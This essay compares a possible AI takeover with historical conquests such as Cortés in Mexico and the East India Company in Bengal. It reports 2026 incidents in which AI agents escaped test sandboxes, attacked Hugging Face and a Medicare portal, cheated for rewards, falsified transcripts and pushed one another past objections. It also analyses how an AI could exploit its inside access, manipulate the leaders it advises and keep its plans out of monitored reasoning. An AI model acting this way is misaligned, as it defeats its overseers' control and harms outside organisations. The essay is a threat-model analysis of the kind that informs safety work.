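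Until Tenochtitlan fell, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés at least as much as he was using them. Yet Spain ended up ruling them all. David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press, thinks the two sides understood the alliance differently. A victorious city in central Mexico usually collected taxes from the defeated and left them to run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct control Spain imposed.

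The structure of the coalition also favoured Cortés. Navarrete describes independent armies, jealous of one another and united only by their alliance with the Spaniards. Anyone who wanted to coordinate them had to go through Cortés. Townsend adds that ships kept bringing him men, horses and powder, and that his allies noticed. Some allies left during the siege and later returned. The usual explanation is that the Mexica priests had predicted a great victory within eight days and it did not come. In his own account, Cortés places the allies' return right after another ship arrived.

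Cortés's treatment of Xicotencatl shows how far the balance of power had shifted by the spring of 1521. Maxixcatzin was dead and his heir was a boy, so Xicotencatl was becoming the strongest man in Tlaxcala. Cortés had him hanged for desertion just before the siege, and the rulers of Tlaxcala accepted it. Hassig finds the charge hard to believe, since other allies came and went without punishment, and he suspects that a rival Tlaxcalan general encouraged Cortés.

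Hassig observes that the Tlaxcalans, the Mexica and other groups in Mexico each had their own interests. Nobody was defending "Indian" interests against Spanish ones, and only Cortés saw the conflict as having two sides. I expect AI would likewise face human groups with separate interests while it remains useful to them.

 

A company that uses AI to beat a competitor, or a government that uses it against a hostile neighbour, is thinking about that rival rather than about any conflict between humanity's interests and AI's.

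### An outsider that people know

More than a billion people now use AI systems each week, and these systems learned to write from human writing. If one of them were misaligned, it would have its own interests, but most users would still treat it as a product. Because nobody would have recognised it as an outsider, it would avoid the suspicion that the Spaniards faced when they landed.

An AI would also lack an advantage the Spaniards had as allies. They were valuable to Tlaxcala partly because Tenochtitlan had no Spaniards on its side. An AI company sells the same system to both sides of most disputes, so a faction gains little by allying with the AI unless it gets a better version or uses it more boldly.

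AI is already good at winning people over in conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

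Cortés needed allies who would risk their lives in a siege, which is a much greater commitment than giving money to a charity or shifting one's view of a policy. But an AI in its early stages would mostly need small favours, so the canvassing result is still relevant and worrying.

Some users also become attached. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people who were randomly assigned to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who used the chatbot most each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, the model had not encouraged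 them to protest.

However, surveys suggest that many people are wary of AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

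This distrust could help defenders pass laws or rally people in a crisis. It protects less well against alliances, because people ally with those they distrust when they have a worse enemy, as the Tlaxcalans did. Many of the people in these surveys already use AI without trusting it.

### People with AI advisers

In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI advisers to one side in a war end up as the real rulers. It is hard to imagine only one side having such advisers when AI is so widely available. A gap in quality is more plausible, and Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might take over if it were somewhat better than the others around it. Unlike Cortés, who never had men advising both Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan, a misaligned model could have copies advising both sides, which would be worse because it would not matter to the AI which side won.

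The AI's advice then has to be good enough to win the war. In his talk, Kokotajlo gives modest examples, such as a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when the shot will hit. The Tlaxcalans show that a large army can turn a modest advantage into a decisive one. But an army can use such a rifle without letting an AI choose its enemies, just as Cortés's allies used his horsemen while planning much of the war themselves.

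Kokotajlo uses the word "somehow" for the step from adviser to ruler, where the scenario most needs detail. The Mexican coalition suggests one mechanism. If a leader's generals and ministers all did their planning through the same AI, it could influence what each of them knew about the others, as Cortés could with his allies. It could turn the leader against an inconvenient general by supplying evidence of treason. But Cortés also had soldiers who would hang a man on his orders, while an adviser has only the authority that people give it. People can ignore its advice until they have handed over decisions that they can't easily take back.

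The last step, using obedient people to put down the rest, has the strongest historical support. The Tlaxcalans went on fighting for Spain, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. In return, they kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century. They also promoted an account in which they had welcomed Cortés from the start, which Carballo contrasts with a map by the neighbouring Otomi that shows Spanish horsemen cutting off heads. A group that did well under an AI's rule might also prefer to forget how the alliance began.

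### When hostility costs supporters

Familiarity helps an AI as long as people see it as a tool or a friend. It helps most during entry, when the AI needs people to do things for it without asking why. It could also help during seizure, if the AI acts through a human leader whose supporters think they are fighting for him.

Open violence did not necessarily end local support for a conqueror. That depended on whether the victims belonged to the people whose help he needed. Cortés kept his support in Tlaxcala after the massacre at Cholula, which people there had wanted. But the massacre of Mexica nobles at their festival the following spring turned Tenochtitlan, where he was living, against him.

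An AI that attacked one country on behalf of another might therefore keep its supporters in the country it was helping. But an attack on people in general would give everyone the shared interest that the peoples of Mexico lacked. Copies of an AI also share a reputation. If one copy shut down a hospital, users elsewhere would have good reason to ask whether the copy on their phones would do the same, and the AI could lose supporters in many countries within a day.

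The AI would then be a recognised outsider, as Cortés was when he landed. Some people might still side with it, most likely a government that was losing a war and saw no other way to survive. They would be allying with an outsider against a nearer enemy, as the Tlaxcalans did, but they would have much better reason than the Tlaxcalans had to expect that their ally would want to rule them too.

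## Working inside monitored institutions

An AI's developers are the people best placed to recognise it as an outsider. They can study it for months before anyone else uses it, and they decide what it may do afterwards. Moctezuma learned a good deal about Cortés from his spies and painters, but he had no part in shaping him and no authority to send him home.

An AI also begins inside the institution it would have to overcome, so it skips much of the entry phase. Cortés took more than six months to get from the coast to Tenochtitlan, while a model first runs on its developer's own computers.

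The best evidence on how useful this position is comes from an incident in July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published long accounts of what the agents did and who noticed.

### Five powers over a model

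A developer can test a model, record what it does, retrain it, restrict it and delete it.

Developers test a model by giving it a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They can repeat the test thousands of times with small changes, and the model normally remembers nothing between runs. By contrast, when Moctezuma tested Cortés by offering him tribute to turn back, Cortés also learned from the offer. But testing can itself be dangerous. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards used in the versions its customers get.

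The developer can also record everything, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote, while considering the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Mexica spies never obtained anything as useful about Cortés. But it is hard to find such a sentence in time. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

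Records help only if they are accurate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents researching how to falsify their own transcripts. It found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. These claims are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own.

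Retraining has no real precedent in the conquests. A developer can change a model's behaviour by rewarding some actions and penalising others, whereas Moctezuma could not retrain Cortés to be less greedy. Training can also make a model's behaviour worse by accident. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the incident that its models had earned rewards in training for cheating on their tasks. They cheated more as training went on, and one of these training runs contributed to the model that led the attack.

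After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into systems outside their task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The result is preliminary and comes from the company whose safeguards were in question, but it suggests that restrictions can make a model much safer.

A developer's most drastic power is to delete a model, which works only if the developer knows where every copy is. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the research models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the files that store a model. Six days later it shut down another version it had missed.

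### What the inside position gives the AI

An AI needs access to be useful. A coding agent has to read the company's code, and a research agent has to run programs on the company's machines, which may also hold the model's own weights and the tools that monitor it. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. This was unrelated to Hugging Face, and control of the cluster would probably have been more valuable to a conqueror.

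People also give an AI authority to act for them, because approving each step would take almost as long as doing the work. Cortés had to persuade strangers that he spoke for a king, but an AI agent that orders equipment or changes a password is already acting for the institution, so staff have little reason to question it.

Some of this authority is over other AIs. Three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, produced METR's report. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI also uses its own models to search its records. A model that reads other models' records helps determine what people find out. There is no sign that any model abused this role in 2026, but a misaligned model in it could do a great deal of harm, especially if it had the same faults as the models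 it was checking.

Finally, an AI can know a lot about its overseers, because developers and researchers publish papers on how they test models. Some of the agents in July read the paper describing their own test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had reached the answer, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. Their elaborate attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and most of them already had the answer they needed.

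### Velázquez and Cortés

Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, is a closer match for an AI developer than Moctezuma. Velázquez chose Cortés, helped to equip him and told him what to do. His instructions of October 1518 authorized exploration and trade but not founding a settlement. He wanted the expedition to succeed because he expected to profit from it, just as a developer expects to profit from its AI.

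Velázquez also began to distrust Cortés before the fleet was ready, and Cortés hurried out of Santiago in November to avoid losing his command. Velázquez then sent orders to arrest him at other Cuban ports, where Cortés was still collecting men and supplies. Bernal Díaz recalls that Cortés won over some of the people who were supposed to stop him, and that the local authorities thought him too strong to seize. By the time Cortés left Cuba in February 1519, Velázquez had known of the danger for about three months, but the men he relied on to stop Cortés were unwilling to do it.

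After that Velázquez, the governor, depended on news by sea. In July 1519 Cortés sent a ship to Spain with treasure and letters for the king, hoping to win royal approval without going through Velázquez. The ship stopped in Cuba on the way, and Velázquez learned what Cortés was doing, but the force he sent under Narváez didn't sail until the following March. The royal court in Santo Domingo, which feared a war between Spaniards, sent a judge to restrain Narváez, but Narváez put the judge on a ship and sent him away. So the people responsible for controlling Cortés were quarrelling with each other before they reached him. In late May Cortés attacked at night, captured Narváez and took over his army.

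Kokotajlo treats the episode as infighting, but it also shows how enforcement can fail. The armed men Velázquez sent to arrest Cortés wanted the same gold as Cortés, who could offer them more of it.

A developer can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, so it does not have to send an army that could be won over with gold. But people must decide to cut the model off, and the developer may rely on other AIs to tell them when. In July the research model led the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had not sent these agents to police anyone, so they are not an exact equivalent of Narváez's men, but they came across misconduct by another model and some of them joined in. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, until another agent ordered it to go ahead and gave it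 a six-minute deadline. A developer that uses one model to guard another needs some reason to think that the guard won't behave like this.

Velázquez lost an expedition and its profits but remained governor of Cuba. The comparison with him is limited because a developer that lost control of an AI capable of taking over would be one of the victims.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company is a better example than Cortés of a conqueror that started with a recognised place in the society it took over. From 1698 it collected rents in three villages on the site of Calcutta, under the Mughal emperor's authority. In 1717 the emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year.

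The nawabs of Bengal, who nominally governed for the emperor but ruled for themselves, could see that the Company was abusing its position. Its employees used the customs exemption for their private business, and in 1756 it strengthened its fort at Calcutta without permission. The new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered it to stop, and when it didn't, he captured Calcutta. This oversight was quick and at first effective, but it failed because the Company had ships and soldiers at Madras, beyond his reach. Robert Clive brought a force from there and retook the city in January 1757.

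Clive then used what the Company knew about the nawab's court. Siraj ud-Daulah had quarrelled with his bankers and with Mir Jafar, one of his commanders, and they agreed to help replace him. At Plassey in June, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but most of the nawab's army stood aside. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and replaced him three years later with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

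Mir Qasim made the last serious attempt to restrain the Company from inside. He couldn't make its employees pay customs duties, so in 1763 he abolished the duties for everybody, which took away the employees' advantage over local merchants. The Company went to war with him, and in 1764 it defeated the combined armies of Mir Qasim, the emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The next year the emperor appointed the Company *diwan*, the official who collected taxes, for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

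The Company gained its most powerful office only after it had beaten everyone who could have refused to grant it. Its earlier privileges gave it money, a base and knowledge of who at court was ready to betray whom, but they did not win the battles. If the Company had owned nothing outside Bengal, its history there might have ended in 1756. An AI with a trusted position in a company or government but no machines or allies elsewhere would be in the same situation.

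The office was very useful for holding Bengal, though. A nawab kept the throne and responsibility for criminal justice, and Indian officials continued to collect taxes until 1772 for an employer that most people never saw. An AI that acquired legal authority this way might not need to force many people to do anything new, because they could follow their usual procedures and send the results somewhere else.

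The slow pace is also worrying. The East India Company took 67 years to go from holding three villages to collecting Bengal's taxes, and each step could pass for a commercial dispute or a quarrel over the succession. The Mexica knew at once that the Spaniards had arrived, but it's much less obvious when someone in Bengal should have raised the alarm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found each other on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California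 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's own chronology shows what its monitoring picked up:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find signs of a serious internal break-in and take the affected system offline |
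| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face; no alert at OpenAI identifies it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

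OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible, and almost eight weeks from when it first saw related behaviour. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the attack and published the news. Programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and access keys, it discovered that Hugging Face had already done so.

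The alerts worked several times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. A large institution can have all the evidence it needs and still not put it together, and more recording would make this problem worse.

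OpenAI was slower than Velázquez relative to the speed of what each was watching. Velázquez needed about seven months to send a force after Cortés, far longer than OpenAI's nine days, but the conquest was still going on when he acted. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

METR's investigation can't establish how well OpenAI detected and handled all this. OpenAI set the terms of the review, according to Fortune (2026). The review covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also says that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected how it drafted the report, though it stands by its conclusions about the agents. OpenAI is still the main source on the alerts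 and its own delays.

### The other breaches of 2026

The Medicare case was smaller and took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says the data consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it has found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Ministers called the incident low-impact but unacceptable, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

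Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review that it began because of Hugging Face. It waited another 29 days before emailing a public inbox for security tips. The Australian agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

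Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from test environments and reached the systems of real outside organisations. Agents from OpenAI and Meta had done the same. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five such cases in the three companies' disclosures. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the field needed shared standards for building and securing such tests.

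Testing companies can also be a weak point. OpenAI reports that Irregular, an outside firm, mistakenly left a test connected to the internet and that the model broke into a website. Irregular paused its tests and told OpenAI that other laboratories had experienced related incidents in the same testing environment. An AI also works inside its developer's suppliers, some of which may monitor it less carefully.

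The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in agents under observation. According to Cross, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 14%. A test meant to provoke bad behaviour would also find more of it than ordinary use does. The Inquirer reports that in one case an Anthropic model used social engineering, meaning it deceived people to achieve its goal.

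Outsiders uncovered another episode in September. OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The wiki's volunteer moderators began deleting the posts in June. The activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site, so the researchers who published the story think the company found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public. Monitoring may have worked reasonably well in this case without anyone outside the company knowing.

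Later cases give mixed evidence on how well monitoring works. On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. In October about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which noticed them itself. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they were part of an experiment by the firm Trajectory Labs on how agents behave when their task is impossible. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

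### Caught, or caught late

On the favourable reading of this record, developers kept enough evidence to reconstruct what happened and then changed how they work, a second chance at supervision that Velázquez never got with Cortés. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in a forbidden way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. In November OpenAI began a trial that gives four outside research groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, although Inc. Russia notes that the company can still withhold material.

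A skeptic would point out who found these incidents: Hugging Face and Epoch AI detected the attacks on themselves, volunteers cleaned up the wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another breach had prompted it to search. The September alarm took two hours, which is fast, but agents like those that attacked Hugging Face can do a lot in that time.

Incident counts don't settle the disagreement. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI replies that every large developer faces the same risks. METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.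 Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands more possible incidents.

None of these totals shows how good the monitoring is, because that depends on how many incidents went undetected. If a developer knows of 80 incidents and its monitoring catches 80% of all incidents, there were 100. If it catches 20%, there were 400. A company that searches harder will also look worse than one that doesn't search, because it will find more incidents. Anthropic says it reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the review was to detect a breach.

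Even poor monitoring may be enough for early warning. If a flawed model misbehaves 80 times, a system that catches one incident in five will almost certainly catch at least one. The developer can then retrain or withdraw every copy of the model. The Mexica had no such advantage, since they could not learn from one captured Spaniard how to change all the others. Monitoring helps much less against a model that behaves well until it has a single good opportunity.

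### None of these was a takeover attempt

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the Medicare agent was trying to get statistics. METR thinks the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for answers. Neither account describes an attempt to gain lasting power over people. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

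So these incidents are a poor guide to how often a model would try to take over, and a better guide to what a developer would notice if it did. They could still mislead in either direction on the second question. OpenAI had removed many of its usual safeguards and had unintentionally set impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI has since found that its normal safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

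On the other hand, the agents left a huge amount of evidence. They announced discoveries to each other and wrote out their doubts before ignoring them. OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, since they focused mostly on the automated scorer. A misaligned AI seeking control would have more reason to hide from people. If it took nine days to trace a noisy attack that the victim had already announced, a quiet one could go untraced for much longer.

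A human-level AI monitored by its developer would still be at a serious disadvantage compared with Cortés. It would have to keep its plans out of its written reasoning and avoid revealing them in any of millions of runs, and an engineer who read one incriminating transcript could end the whole attempt. Cortés could discuss his plans with his captains in Spanish in front of Moctezuma's nobles without being understood.

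Monitoring would handicap an AI most during entry. The handicap would shrink as the AI gained machines or allies beyond its developer's reach, as the Company had at Madras, and it would shrink faster if AIs did more of the monitoring. By the holding phase, monitoring might help the AI, because an AI that controlled its developer would also control the transcripts and the alarms. A superintelligence might hide its intentions well enough to pass every test before release. The events of 2026 don't show whether it could, because the agents that year made little effort to hide and several institutions still missed them.

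## Defenders who expect the attempt

The institutions that missed the agents' activity in 2026 at least knew that AI systems might misbehave, whereas Moctezuma and Atahualpa had no general warning about conquistadors. If the conquests depended on surprise, an AI would have a harder task than Cortés did, because people have discussed AI takeover for decades.

A defender who expects an attack may know any of four things, and can know one without the others:

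- **Presence:** someone is coming.
- **Ability:** what he can do.
- **Intention:** what he wants.
- **Remedy:** what would stop him.

### What the two emperors knew

Moctezuma's watchers had told him about the Spaniards before Cortés landed. He also learned a good deal about their ability. Cortés wrote that Aztec envoys stayed in his camp for much of the war against Tlaxcala and saw what his men could do. But Moctezuma did not reliably know what the Spaniards intended. They called themselves ambassadors, and he could interpret even the massacre at Cholula as Tlaxcala using its new allies to settle a score.

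He also had few remedies, since neither tribute nor assassination worked. The Mexica quickly found better ones, but only after they had let Cortés into the city and the fighting had begun. They attacked from rooftops and removed the bridges on the causeways, where horses were of little use, and they expelled him less than eight months after he entered. During the later siege, they drove stakes into the lake bed to catch his boats and tied captured swords to poles to use against cavalry.

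When Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa, 13 years after Cortés landed in Mexico, he could copy Cortés, but news of what had happened to Moctezuma had apparently never reached the Incas. Atahualpa's envoy visited Pizarro's men on the march and, according to Spanish accounts, reported that they were poor fighters whom a couple of hundred warriors could tie up. In the same accounts, Atahualpa admits that he had planned to capture the Spaniards himself and breed from their horses. His captors had an obvious motive to claim this, but it would explain why he brought thousands of lightly armed followers into a walled square. He knew the Spaniards were there but misjudged their ability and their intentions.

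Both emperors would probably have acted differently if they had known what the Spaniards intended, so surprise mattered. But an AI would need people to trust one particular system at one particular time, which they might do even if they knew about AI takeover in general. Moctezuma, for example, was suspicious of the Spaniards for months and still received them.

### Japan, 1853

Japan had about a year's notice of the American expedition that ended its seclusion. The shogunate, Japan's military government, let the Dutch trade at Nagasaki and required them to report foreign news. It learned that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, and in 1842 it withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. In the summer of 1852 the Dutch reported that the United States was about to send warships to ask for trade. The chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, showed the report to a few lords. The shogunate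 did little else before Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four ships in July 1853.

Perry delivered a letter from the American president and promised to come back for an answer. Over the next seven months, the shogunate did more to prepare than it had in the previous year. It asked the lords for advice, began building a line of island batteries to protect Edo (now Tokyo), and lifted its ban on building large ships. But it could not build a navy in that time. When Perry returned with a larger fleet in February 1854, the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships for supplies.

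Warning helped Japan stay independent, because the news from China persuaded officials that a war would go badly. But the United States had sent Perry to secure supplies, protection for shipwrecked sailors and eventually trade, not to conquer Japan, so a concession could satisfy it. A misaligned AI might want something people could not concede.

The case is more useful as evidence of how people respond to a warning. An accurate report from a good source had less effect than the sight of four ships. Johnson (2026) has a similar worry about AI in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*. He thinks people took nuclear weapons seriously because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but treat AI as a curiosity because they have no comparable picture of it.

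### Manco Inca, 1536

Manco Inca had governed beside the Spaniards in Cuzco for more than two years, so he knew how few they were and how they fought. In the spring of 1536 he escaped and besieged the city with tens of thousands of men, perhaps more than 100,000. About 190 Spaniards and their native allies held it.

Manco's forces had adapted to Spanish tactics. They threw *bolas*, weighted cords that tangled a horse's legs, and set fire to Cuzco's thatched roofs with red-hot slingstones. In the mountains, his general Quizo Yupanqui let Spanish relief columns march into narrow gorges, then blocked the way out and rolled boulders down on them. At Ollantaytambo, Manco rode a captured horse while his men diverted a river to flood the ground under the Spanish cavalry.

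These methods depended on terrain. When Quizo attacked Lima, on the flat coast, Spanish horsemen charged and killed him. Cuzco was also a poor place for these methods, because the Spaniards could ride out into open ground and had retaken the fortress above the city early in the siege. Manco's soldiers were mostly farmers, and many went home to plant. In the spring of 1537 Almagro came back from Chile with several hundred Spaniards, and the siege ended.

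Manco therefore had all four kinds of knowledge and still lost Cuzco. By the time he had learned enough, his enemies held a defensible city and had local people fighting for them. But he kept an independent state in the forest at Vilcabamba, which lasted until 1572.

### Adwa, 1896

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, learned of Italy's intentions from a treaty he had signed in 1889. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy as a go-between with other governments, but the Italian text required him to, which made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. He discovered the difference in 1890, when European governments told him to write to them through Rome. He rejected the treaty and spent the next few years buying rifles and artillery, mostly from Italy's rivals. Italy itself had supplied some of his weapons when it considered him an ally.

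On 1 March 1896 Menelik had about 100,000 men near Adwa, most of them with rifles. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had between 15,000 and 18,000. Baratieri's columns lost touch with each other during a night march through badly mapped mountains, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one at a time. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

Menelik needed the six years' notice because he could not have armed so many men in a few weeks. He also needed weapons he could buy, and several governments were willing to sell them. He persuaded regional rulers to march together, though they had often fought each other. He was also lucky that Baratieri, under pressure from Rome, attacked when he did. Both armies were running out of food, and Menelik might otherwise have had to withdraw within days. But Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital the next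 year.

One modern equivalent of Menelik's rifles is AI that guards against other AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. The comparison is imperfect because an AI, unlike Menelik's Italian rifles, may have goals of its own.

### What people know about AI

People know much more about the presence of powerful AI than Moctezuma knew about Cortés, because companies announce their models and sell access to them. Outsiders know less about what the models can do, since the strongest may stay inside a company for months. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on an Axios investigation that drew on accounts from more than two dozen people. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were better than anything on the market at mathematics,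 science and AI research, and harder to control.

The largest gap in the defenders' knowledge is what a future AI will want. Moctezuma could in principle have bribed one of Cortés's captains to tell him what the Spaniards wanted, but no informant can reveal the goals of a model that hasn't been trained yet. Its developers will shape those goals but can't reliably predict them.

But the evidence about current models has changed quickly. In January 2026, Johnson wrote that he had never seen an AI pursue an intent of its own. By the end of July, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that agents could do serious harm while pursuing something nobody had asked for.

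In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that researchers can now look productively for a remedy. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if it is spent on alignment.

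This is a reasonable case for slowing down now, but defenders who are warned early have plenty of time and little idea what to do with it, and by the time they have much better evidence, it may be too late to use it. Menelik didn't face this problem because everyone already knew that rifles worked.

### What they have done about it

| Date (2026) | Response |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training |
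| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use |
| 30 November | Amodei says Anthropic has delayed its next model |
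| 3 December | The White House and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

People inside the AI companies have raised the alarm, as have outside critics. Amodei's September essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies, and uses its title as a slogan. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's proposal. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them.

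The pauses have been short. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first, which came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and moved resources towards safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the September pause as the second in three months. Training resumed less than a week after the announcement, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. OpenAI said that it would not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, and that more pauses were possible.

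The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI cut the models off from the internet before it started again. The company has also built a system called Control Room, which must give every research task permission before a model can produce output. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, the models covered by this rule stop too. This is an improvement, but it shortens only the time between the decision to stop a model and the stop itself. In September the alarm took up to 15 minutes to go off, and staff then had to see it and decide what to do.

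Anthropic's delay is longer and, unusually, did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued.

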